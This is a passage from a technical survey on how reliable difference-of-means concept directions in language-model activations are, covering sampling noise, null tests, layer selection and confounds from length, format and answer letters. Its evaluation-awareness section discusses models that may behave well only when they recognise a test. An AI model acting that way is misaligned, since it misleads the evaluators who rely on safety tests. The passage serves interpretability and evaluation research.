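|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 28.6 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 27% | 270 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 500 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

A gap of 2 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.92. That gap may be more misleading than a gap of 12.8, because 0.92 looks like an ordinary good result.

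The effective dimension is a summary, and smaller axes can still matter. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, applied the same formula to 1,036 concept vectors and got an effective dimension of 10.3, but they needed 46 directions to account for 90% of the vectors' squared length.

### How many examples are enough

Let δ be the true difference between the group means, that is, the contrast that unlimited examples of the same kind would give, and let Δ be its length. The estimate is δ plus noise. In many dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to δ, so the squared lengths add as in Pythagoras' theorem. With n examples in each group, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is therefore about

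cos θ ≈ Δ / √(Δ² + 2 tr(Σ)/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (2 tr(Σ)/Δ²) × cos²θ / (1 − cos²θ)

With 50 examples per group, 4,096 equal dimensions and a true gap of 2 standard deviations, the cosine is only 0.15, so the estimate is 81 degrees from the truth. The number of examples needed for a better estimate depends heavily on the dimension:

| Cosine with the true direction | Examples per group, 4,096 dimensions | Examples per group, 100 dimensions |
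|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 680 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 2,000 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 8,700 | 210 |
| 0.95 | 19,000 | 460 |

Doubling the true gap cuts these numbers to a quarter. Enlarging only one group helps less than enlarging both. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) holds the concept examples fixed and proves that the variance of the contrast falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison examples. This variance comes only from the comparison group. With 50 concept examples and a million random ones, the contrast still has half the squared noise of a 50-against-50 contrast.

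Real datasets seem to need far fewer examples than the 4,096-dimensional column suggests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared directions from small samples with a reference built from 500 pairs. For most of its 36 datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. If the small samples came from the same 500 pairs, these figures are slightly too high, and a cosine of 0.90 with the reference would correspond to about 0.87 with the true direction.

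### Held-out scores and split halves

The simplest remedy for spurious separation is to build the direction on some examples and score it on others. If the labels are shuffled, the held-out AUROC averages 0.5. Related examples have to stay on the same side of the split. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) keeps the true and false versions of each statement together, because their shared topic would otherwise leak across the split.

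A direction can score well on held-out examples and still be inaccurate. Assuming equal variances, if two groups' means differ by 10 standard deviations along the true direction, a direction 60 degrees away still separates them by 5 on new examples. That gives an AUROC above 0.999.

*Split-half cosine* measures the direction itself. The researcher divides the examples at random into two halves, builds a direction from each, and takes the cosine between them. If r is the average over many such splits, the *Spearman–Brown correction* estimates how well two directions built from full-sized samples would agree:

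r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of r_full estimates the cosine between the full-data direction and the true one. For example, a split-half cosine of 0.5 gives r_full = 0.67 and an estimated cosine of 0.82 with the true direction.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to directions contrasting pleased with annoyed messages. It used 100 pairs in each language, spread over 25 topics. Ten topics were used to choose a layer, and the other fifteen were repeatedly split into groups of seven and eight. Keeping each topic within one group prevented the halves from agreeing just because they shared subject matter. Across four models, agreement at the final token was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

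The lowest Yoruba figure, 0.101, may be no better than chance. The cosine between two pure-noise directions averages zero but typically differs from zero by about 1/√D_eff, which is 0.016 for 4,096 effective dimensions and 0.1 for 100. When Said and colleagues divided the topics differently, the same model's agreement ranged from −0.117 to 0.275. A trained probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of held-out messages correctly, so the activations did contain information about sentiment, but the difference of means had not produced a consistent direction for it.

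*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses split-half cosine as a ceiling when comparing two different directions, because even two noisy estimates of the same direction rarely have a cosine close to 1. If two directions each have a split-half cosine of 0.6, a cosine of 0.5 between them, computed across halves, suggests a true cosine of about 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

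*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from separate halves of a group of ten speakers. The two "happy" directions had a cosine of 0.60 with each other, while "happy" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.59, so a different emotion was nearly as close as the same emotion in other voices. "Sad" was much more distinct, as the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion. When all ten speakers contributed to every direction, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared voices.

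The *bootstrap*, another way to measure noise, repeatedly draws examples with replacement from each group and recomputes the result. It works well for a number such as held-out accuracy, and Said and colleagues resampled their test topics 1,000 times to get intervals for their probes. But it can make a direction look more reliable than it is, because every resample shares the chance errors of the original sample. If the labels are shuffled, the original contrast is pure noise, and resampling adds about the same amount of noise. The rebuilt directions will therefore have a cosine of about 1/√2, or 0.71, with the original, while directions built from separate halves of the data would have a cosine of about zero with each other.

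### Null directions

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* for trained probes. They trained a probe on the real labels and again on randomised ones, then reported the difference between the two scores. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* adapts this to differences of means. It computes a *null direction* by keeping the prompts, the averaging and the choice of layers the same and shuffling only the labels that define the direction.

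The shuffle has to respect how the real direction came about. With matched pairs, the researcher swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. With a ranking, the researcher shuffles the scores, ranks the examples again and applies the same cut-off. Repeating this B times gives a distribution of scores to compare with the real one, and an estimated p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

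The smallest possible p-value with 100 shuffles is 1/101, or about 0.01. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), label-shuffle tests on several models all reached this floor, although the observed effects ranged from 0.302 to 0.761. The null ranges are more informative here, since they show that even the smallest effect was well outside its null range of −0.087 to 0.074. A hundred shuffles are also too few to correct for testing many layers, a limitation that *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) notes in its own null. For example, a Bonferroni correction over 32 layers requires a p-value below 0.0016, and therefore at least 639 shuffles.

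Wei and colleagues prove that shuffling gives a valid test of whether two groups' means differ if the statistic is the length of the contrast, the data are normally distributed, and the groups are the same size. This guarantee no longer holds if the statistic divides by the spread of the projections, as a t-statistic does. In one of their examples, the two groups had the same mean but differently shaped distributions, and the test using the t-statistic still gave a significant result. Since d′ also divides by the spread, it could also give a significant result when the means are equal.

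*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a random direction, drawn to match the covariance of the activations, to test whether any typical direction in activation space would have the observed effect. It uses shuffled labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce that effect.

### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often report the highest AUROC over all layers. Even if the labels are random and each layer's held-out AUROC averages 0.5, the highest of many will be above 0.5. With 50 held-out examples per group, chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.06 in either direction, so the highest of 32 independent values would average about 0.62. The actual average is lower because neighbouring layers have similar activations, and the best way to measure it is to repeat the whole search on shuffled labels.

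Vicidomini did this for a truth direction in a small model, using 45 pairs of true and false statements. The direction was the main axis of the paired differences rather than their mean. Over 200 shuffles, the best of 29 layers had an average AUROC of 0.588, and 5% of the shuffles exceeded 0.664. The real direction scored 0.938, so choosing the best layer can't explain its score.

Choosing the layer on separate examples removes most of this luck. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) checked its results with nested cross-validation, which repeats this separation over several splits, and found a bias of at most 0.010. Its random-label controls scored 0.500.

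But a random direction can score well above 0.5 even when scored on separate data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied directions that distinguish texts complying with a written rule from texts violating it. They generated random directions, used validation examples to choose the best of 17 layers, and measured an average AUROC of 0.71 on other examples.

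This is possible because the labels used for scoring were real. Compliant and violating texts differ in many ways, so a random direction will usually overlap slightly with a real difference, pointing the right way at some layers and the wrong way at others. Choosing the best layer selects one where it points the right way, and the overlap carries over to new examples. More data doesn't necessarily help. In a sentiment task, the figure was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs. Without any choice of layer, random directions in their comparison tasks averaged 0.49 to 0.51. Sadhu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the baseline separately for each search, and a published score needs to be compared with that baseline instead of 0.5.

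### A study of 1,036 concept vectors

In October 2026 Scherbakov and colleagues tested reliability on a much larger scale. They defined 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as warmth and coldness, and had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side of every pair. The stories covered five languages and ten genres. Each story had a partner with the same setup but the opposite concept. They computed the vector for each pair as the difference between the mean activations on its two sets of stories.

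For each concept pair, they split the stories into two halves with 500 stories per side in each, kept paired stories in the same half, and built a vector from each half. In the three models they tested this way, the median cosine between the two vectors was 0.994 to 0.995.

Separating the concepts took fewer stories than getting a stable direction. With 8 stories per side, the median held-out AUROC was already 0.81 to 0.93, but two independently built vectors had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. The noise formula predicts the 128-story cosines almost exactly from the 8-story ones. For 500 stories, it predicts a cosine of about 0.98, which is somewhat below the observed value, probably because the half-splits kept partners together, which cancelled much of the variation between setups, while the smaller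 samples drew the two sides independently.

Some concepts needed more stories than others before their vectors converged. Egoism against altruism, truthfulness against lying, and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% in every model. Vectors generally converged more slowly when the two sides used similar words. The similarity between the two sides' word frequencies, which anyone can compute without running a model, had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with slow convergence.

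With so many concepts, some directions lay close together. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy against indifference and 0.850 with care against harm, compared with a median of 0.163 over all other concepts. To test whether such neighbours were distinct, Scherbakov and colleagues compared each vector's distance from its nearest neighbour with its own sampling error. They measured the neighbour's cosine across halves so that shared noise couldn't make two concepts look more alike. With both quantities expressed as the sine of an angle, the distance was at least 2.4 times the error for every concept in all three models, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between neighbours.

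But both halves used stories written by the same two models. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from one writer's stories with vectors from the other's, the median cosine fell to about 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees, although each vector still classified the other writer's stories almost perfectly. Warmth and empathy are only 19 degrees apart, so changing the writer typically moved a vector by more than the angle between these two concepts. Neighbouring vectors may well move together when the writer changes, but the split-half test can't show whether they do.

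### Reproducible confounds

Random halves differ only in which examples they contain. Anything that affects both halves equally, such as the author, prompt wording or a difference in length between the groups, contributes equally to both directions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, directions meant to detect a model's awareness of being tested had a cosine of 0.9995 between halves with the same framing, but only 0.37 between different framings.

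More examples reduce the noise in a direction whether it tracks the intended property or a confound. Said and colleagues therefore built a second direction at each layer by contrasting long message pairs with short ones, and excluded any layer where the absolute cosine between this direction and the sentiment direction was 0.15 or more. For one model on Yoruba text, with activations averaged over all tokens, the most reproducible layer had a split-half cosine of 0.943, but its sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the length direction.

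## Confounding by length, format and answer position

When the score correlates with length, the contrast direction partly represents length. How much it does so depends on how strong that correlation is and how much length changes the activations compared with how much the property does.

### The confound formula

Suppose that each activation vector is a sum of three parts:

h = b s + c ℓ + noise

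Here s is the score and ℓ is the length of the text (or any other feature), both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vector b is the change in the activations when the score rises by one standard deviation and length stays the same. The vector c is the same thing for length, and the noise is unrelated to both. Let ρ be the correlation between score and length. If average length rises linearly with the score, texts with score s have an average length of ρs, so

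E[h | s] = b s + c ρ s = (b + ρc) s

and the contrast is

d = (b + ρc) × (s̄_U − s̄_L)

This is the covariance identity with the covariance written out. Statisticians know the extra term, ρc, as *omitted-variable bias*.

At a correlation of 0.3, length accounts for only 9% of the variation in the score. Suppose c is perpendicular to b and has five times its norm. If b has norm 1, then ρc has norm 1.5, and their sum, the contrast, has norm √(1 + 1.5²) = 1.80. Its cosine with the property is 1/1.80 = 0.55 (56 degrees), and its cosine with length is 1.5/1.80 = 0.83 (34 degrees).

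| Correlation of score with length, ρ | Cosine with the property | Cosine with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Some real cases must exceed a factor of five. Said and colleagues' Yoruba sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the length direction. If sentiment and length were perpendicular there, length moved the activations at least 13 times as far as sentiment did.

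Length dominates the projections even more than it dominates the cosines. With ρ = 0.3, an extra standard deviation of length shifts a text's projection 7.5 times as far as an extra standard deviation of the property. Without the noise, the projections correlate 0.99 with length and 0.41 with the score. The direction can still appear to work on held-out texts from the same collection, where the AUROC between the top and bottom 10% would be about 0.87. In a new collection where length and the property are unrelated, the AUROC would fall to about 0.63.

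More data doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to b + ρc. Nor does a stricter cut-off. With normally distributed scores, moving from groups of 27% to groups of 1% widens the gap in length from 0.73 to 1.60 standard deviations, and the gap in score grows in the same proportion. (This assumes that length rises linearly with the score, unlike in the earlier example of one-line refusals.)

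### How length gets into activations

Researchers often take a text's activations at its last token, whose position equals the text's length. Some transformers add a position vector to each token at the start. In one such model, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identified five attention heads that encode position a second time, along new directions. Removing position from the output of those heads raised the model's prediction error 38 times as much as control removals did. Models without an initial position vector, such as Llama, also encode length. *LARFT* (2026) predicted the length of a response from the activations at its last token, even in shallow layers.

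*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from activations at different points in a chain of reasoning. If success rates differ between positions, a probe can reach a high AUROC by inferring only the position. The paper therefore trains control probes. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so position is the only thing to learn. Another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. Both controls would also work for a difference of means.

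Mitra and Kumar (2026) show in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that averaging activations over tokens doesn't completely remove the effect of length. They treat each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus independent noise. Averaging over n tokens keeps μ and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the averages for longer texts lie closer to μ and to each other. In their simulation, μ has norm 10 and the noise in each of 4,096 coordinates has standard deviation 1. Their formula gives an expected cosine of 0.71 between the averages of two 100-token texts, and 0.55 if one text has only 30 tokens. The simulated texts have no content, so this difference comes entirely from length.

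The effect was large in real models. Mitra and Kumar compared activations for 164 programming problems, each solved in four languages. Earlier work had concluded that code models represent other languages in a Python-like way. Across four models, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52 to 75% of the variation in closeness to Python.

In the simple model, however, length changes only the spread of the averages. Their expected value is μ for every length, so length would not bias a plain difference of means. It would introduce a bias if the researcher scaled every text's vector to unit norm before averaging. With the simulation's numbers, the scaled vector has a component along μ of about 0.44 for a 10-token text and 0.84 for a 100-token text, so a group of short texts and a group of long ones would have different centroids.

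Tokens in real texts are also not all alike. A marker token that opens every text makes up 1/20 of the average for a 20-token text but 1/500 for a 500-token text. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut the same online comments to different lengths, averaged their embeddings from the language model DeBERTa, and subtracted the mean of the whole collection. The typical similarity between comments was then 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each had their own region, away from the overall mean. A contrast between groups of different lengths would point from one region towards the other, whatever the score was supposed to measure.

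End-of-text tokens can also introduce a length confound. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, reads each caption at a special final token. Mitra and Kumar paired 400 captions of various lengths with one image of random noise. Caption length explained 21% of the variation in similarity at the final token, but less than 1% when they averaged over all tokens. They attribute this to attention, which lets the final token of a longer caption draw on more context. Averaging worked better for CLIP but worse for code models, so researchers have to check the readout they use for length effects.

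Reading the activations before the model starts writing doesn't remove length either. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict the length of a model's answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the average error was 42.3 tokens, against 58.7 for always guessing the median. Predictions from the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of that improvement, so part of the signal is that some questions need longer answers.

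Merzouk and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate how many tokens remain at each point in an answer. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. Because "Wait" is a typical sign that a model is about to backtrack, directions for backtracking, such as those of Venhoff and colleagues, may partly represent having more left to write. The evidence is limited, since all 55 cases involve the same word and the probe may just respond to that word.

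### How length gets into scores

Score and length can be correlated because the property itself goes with length, as when formal documents run longer than text messages, or because the raters favour long texts. The second case is slightly worse. Let t be the true property, and let h depend on t instead of on the score. The contrast then points along r b + ρc, where r is the correlation between the score and t. Random rating errors only shorten the contrast, but a preference for long texts raises ρ and lowers r. With r = 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, the contrast's cosine with the property falls from 0.55 to 0.47.

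Human raters tend to prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds this tendency across several collections of human preferences, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as consistent but modest in its own data. It is hard to say how much of this is bias. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of comparisons. A follow-up had annotators compare the best outputs with versions of the weaker ones rewritten to be longer. This still could not isolate a bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting to a word count may change quality in other ways.

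Researchers who need thousands of scores usually ask a language model for them. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four models judge the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.25. When the researchers held all summaries to a tenth of the article's length, the typical difference fell to about one word, the longer summary won 57% of the decided pairs, and the correlation fell to 0.16.

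These correlations are for pairwise verdicts, so they can't be used directly as ρ for a graded score. If they could, and length moved the activations five times as far as quality did, the cosine between the contrast direction and the quality direction would be 0.62 before the length limit and 0.78 after it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined medical answers, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. Within the same question and judge, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points more. In six-turn conversations, doubling the length was associated with ranking three places higher. Comparing answers only within the same question would therefore not remove the effect of length.

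Length bias varies between judges, and newer ones may have less of it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers that were padded without being improved, and on answers that were cut short. Three judges preferred the padded answers, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44. A Claude model slightly favored the unpadded answers (−0.12), and it chose the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and measured a length bias below 0.011 for every one. It warns that this result covers only one way of asking and one measure of bias.

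GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both that study and Zarei and colleagues' study. Its bias was only 0.010 on the chat questions, but its verdicts on unrestricted summaries correlated clearly with length. The two studies used different measures, and the longer summaries may have been better. The contrast direction ρc is the same vector whether the judge is biased or the longer texts are better. The correlation between score and length in the collection is therefore the number to check, and a researcher can compute it without running the network.

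Zarei and colleagues found that presentation order became the main problem once they had controlled length. When they swapped the two summaries and forced a choice, the judges picked the same slot both times in 24 to 53% of pairs, usually favouring the summary next to the article. This position bias adds only noise to the ranking if researchers randomise the order, but it becomes a confound if one kind of text always comes first. Asking the judge the same question again won't reveal the bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time (a reliability of 0.992) but had one of the strongest position biases.

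Even objectively correct labels can correlate with length. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), hallucinated answers tend to be longer than accurate ones, and simple length statistics often detect them as well as more sophisticated methods. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared one of its probes with a rule that used only length. The probe scored 0.429 and the rule 0.446, and none of five training runs beat the rule. This gives no reason to think that the probe detected anything more useful than length, though it doesn't prove that the probe relied on length.

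An apparent effect of length can also come from another confound. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studied a score from attention heads that supposedly detect unfair answers. In the original data, length separated fair from unfair answers with an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.996, so the researchers predicted that the heads were tracking length instead. They tested this with new prompts that produced answers of very different lengths. The score's correlation with length was −0.758 across all answers, but the relationship reversed among answers to the same prompt. The choice of prompt explained 63.5% of the variation in the score, compared with 43.3% for length and 27.3% for the fairness label.

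### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

Prompts also differ in layout, which matters a great deal for work on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety tests are misleading if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, so researchers have looked in activations for the distinction between tests and ordinary use. They usually compare benchmark questions with messages from real users. Benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, that real messages lack.

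Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Users' requests that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual test | Users' requests from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chats |

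Devbunova first sorted the requests by the type of reasoning they needed and kept those that fitted a benchmark template. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote these requests, and had to preserve the task without saying that it was a test.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the casual requests. To remove this cue, Devbunova used *histogram matching*. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of casual requests from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

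She then read the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B and trained logistic regression probes, which learn weights for predicting a yes-or-no label. One probe learned from the usual comparison, benchmark questions against casual requests. Another learned from all four cells, so that format no longer predicted the label. At layer 24, the probes classified these shares of the prompts as evaluation:

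| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Casual requests | Requests rewritten as benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified 94.5% of rewritten deployment prompts as tests. This rate varied only from 94.3% to 94.6% across the reported layers, so choosing another layer would not have helped. When Devbunova had the requests rewritten in an academic tone but without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it was not responding to formal language.

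The rewriting could have hidden the result, because some of the first rewrites included an answer supplied by DeepSeek-V3. The probe classified 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95% after.

The 7.2% is less convincing as evidence that the second probe had found evaluation awareness. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four cells. ShareGPT supplied all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's topics. It also classified none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although they are tests. The MuTual lines represent casual evaluation poorly, since a single line of dialogue gives little sign of being part of a test. The study does show that making the labels independent of format removes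 most of the probe's reliance on format.

These were trained probes, but the lesson carries over to differences of means. Suppose that evaluation adds b to the mean activation and benchmark format adds c. The usual comparison gives b + c, because every evaluation prompt also has the benchmark format. This is the confound formula with a perfect correlation, and no method can separate b from c using those two groups alone. Averaging the two evaluation cells and subtracting the average of the two deployment cells gives

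½[(b + c) + b] − ½[c + 0] = b

provided that the effects simply add. The benchmark format occurs once on each side and cancels.

The exact percentages may not carry over from probes to difference-of-means directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) places the difference of means and the discriminant directions used for probing at opposite ends of one family. For suitable classes and enough data, logistic probes have the same direction as the discriminant. With fewer examples than dimensions and a small penalty on large weights, they tend towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Devbunova's first probe had 2,152 prompts and 4,096 dimensions.

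A partial confound probably affects a difference of means more than a trained probe, because the probe is a filter and can cancel length. In the example with ρ = 0.3, a regression that predicts the score from noise-free activations would return b exactly.

### Answer letters in multiple-choice contrasts

Many steering experiments use the multiple-choice format that Rimsky and colleagues popularised. The prompt contains a question and two options, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour. The researcher contrasts activations for the two answers. If option A always shows the behaviour, the contrast also contains the difference between answering A and answering B.

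If the behaviour appears under A in a fraction f of the examples, the letter contributes (2f − 1) times the difference in activations between A and B, which is zero when f is one half. It is better to put the behaviour under each letter in exactly half of the examples than to toss a coin for each one. With 50 pairs, coin tosses typically leave 2f − 1 about 0.14 away from zero. If the letter moves the activations five times as far as the behaviour does, its remaining contribution is then 0.7 times as large as the behaviour's.

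Balancing the answer labels does not always remove their influence. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced the letters, and the words "Yes" and "No" where these were the options, in 40 datasets. They steered two chat models and measured how much the preference for the intended answer rose with steering strength. The effect depended on which letter or word stood for that answer. Steering worked better towards B in one dataset and towards A in another. In several datasets, steering lowered the preference for the intended answer on almost half of the inputs. Since the letters cancelled in the average, the dependence probably comes from how the network responds to the vector in a given prompt.

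Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether steering follows the meaning of an answer or its letter. They used NormBank, which labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They built difference-of-means directions from the activations just before the answer, using pairs of situations in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions.

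Suppose a direction is meant to push answers from taboo towards expected, and the answer letters are then reassigned. The direction will favour whichever letter now means expected if it captures meaning, but will still favour C over A if it captures the letters. The table shows the average change in log-likelihood over four models and three contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same norm.

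| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as before) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The first row is the usual test, and it can't distinguish the two explanations. In all the other rows, steering favors the old letter. In the last two rows, where no letter keeps its meaning, steering moves the models slightly away from the intended answer. The models could still do the task after the letters changed, so confusion about the new key doesn't explain the result.

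Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect depended more on an option's identifier than on its position in the list. It was weaker with the new identifiers but carried over to the corresponding one in each sequence, so a direction favouring C also favoured Z and 3.

A small part of each steering vector produced almost all of its effect on the old letters. Gao and colleagues estimated which changes in the activations most affect the model's preference among A, B and C, and split the vector into a component within that small set of directions and a remainder. The component had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the old letters, while the remainder kept 1.0%. The cosine between the full vector and the letter component is only about 0.39, so a researcher who looked at the cosine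 alone might have dismissed the confound as minor. The remainder also hardly steered the model towards the intended answer, so removing the letter component did not reveal a hidden effect on meaning.

Reading the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, cut the effect on the old letters by 98.3%. It also left almost no effect on meaning. Balancing the letters worked better. Gao and colleagues built a direction under each of the six possible letter assignments, averaged the six, and restored the original length. They then measured by how much the shift towards the old letter exceeded the shift towards the intended meaning:

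| Model | Original direction | Balanced direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.655 | −2.964 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.482 | −0.170 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.671 | 0.171 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.822 | −0.862 |
| Average | 0.580 | −0.956 |

A negative number means that steering follows meaning more than letters. Balancing shifted every model toward meaning, although Mistral still slightly favoured the letter. On the original test the balanced direction looks much worse, with an effect of 1.255 instead of 4.624. When the models had to answer with words instead of letters, the balanced direction did better, at 3.910 against 2.845. A researcher who chose between the two directions by the original test would have kept the confounded one. The test used the same six assignments as the construction of the balanced direction, so that direction's performance on an unfamiliar answer format is less certain.

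Letter-following isn't universal. Qwen followed meaning more than letters even with the original direction, and again on a test of logical relations between sentences, where the other three models followed letters. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, OK or good, the average effect followed meaning under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues used different layers and strengths for that dataset, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

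They also tested Rimsky and colleagues' published directions on open questions, which have no answer letters to follow. Three model judges scored 918 responses from two Llama 2 models from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample. The hallucination direction increased hallucination in both multiple-choice and open answers. The refusal direction greatly raised the preference for refusing in multiple-choice questions but did not make the models refuse more in their own words (a change of −0.13, with an interval that includes zero). The sycophancy direction did not reliably raise sycophancy in multiple-choice questions but raised it by 1.11 points in open answers.

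## Dataset composition, correlated concepts and the wording of prompts

If a collection mixes texts from several sources, ranking it by score also sorts it partly by source. The contrast direction then includes a difference between the sources, even when the scores of their texts overlap heavily.

### Two sources in one ranking

Suppose that 90% of the texts come from source A, whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 10% come from source B, whose scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 1. The upper group, the top 10% of the combined ranking, starts at a score of 1.44. About 7.5% of A's texts and 33% of B's score higher than that, which is 6.7% and 3.3% of the whole collection, so B supplies a third of the upper group. B supplies only about 1% of the lower group, the bottom 10%, which ends at −1.23.

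Let b be the change in activations per unit of score, and let g be the difference between a text from B and a text from A with the same score. The contrast is then

d = b × (gap in mean score) + g × (difference in B's share)

which comes to 3.67b + 0.32g at a cut-off of 10%. The last column of the table assumes that g is perpendicular to b and ten times as long.

| Cut-off q | B's share of the upper group | B's share of the lower group | Angle between the contrast and b |
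|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 4% | 37° |
| 27% | 22% | 2% | 38° |
| 10% | 33% | 1% | 41° |
| 1% | 56% | 0.5% | 45° |

At the strictest cut-off, a source with a tenth of the texts supplies over half of the upper group. The direction turns much less than you would expect from the make-up of the groups, because the gap in scores between them also grows. A milder cut-off doesn't fix the error, because most of it is already present when a researcher compares the top half with the bottom half.

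B's higher average causes the problem. If B had the same mean as A but twice the spread, it would supply about a quarter of each group, and g would cancel.

A researcher who knows where each text came from can rank each source separately and take the top and bottom 10% of each. B then makes up a tenth of both groups, so g cancels exactly. The gap in mean score between the groups falls only from 3.67 to 3.51.

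The choice of dataset matters even when the dataset is not a mixture. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. Neuron 221 at first seemed to respond to the meanings of song titles, but its top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with songs, and those from books suggested a third interpretation.

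### Correlated data or overlapping concepts

Two concepts can also rise and fall together across a whole collection. Suppose that their vectors b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and equally long, and that their scores have a correlation of ρ. By the confound formula, the two contrasts point along b₁ + ρb₂ and b₂ + ρb₁, and the cosine between them is

2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

With ρ = 0.3 the cosine is 0.55, although the network represents the two concepts entirely separately. A high cosine between two contrast directions is therefore weak evidence that a network links the concepts, unless the concepts vary independently in the data.

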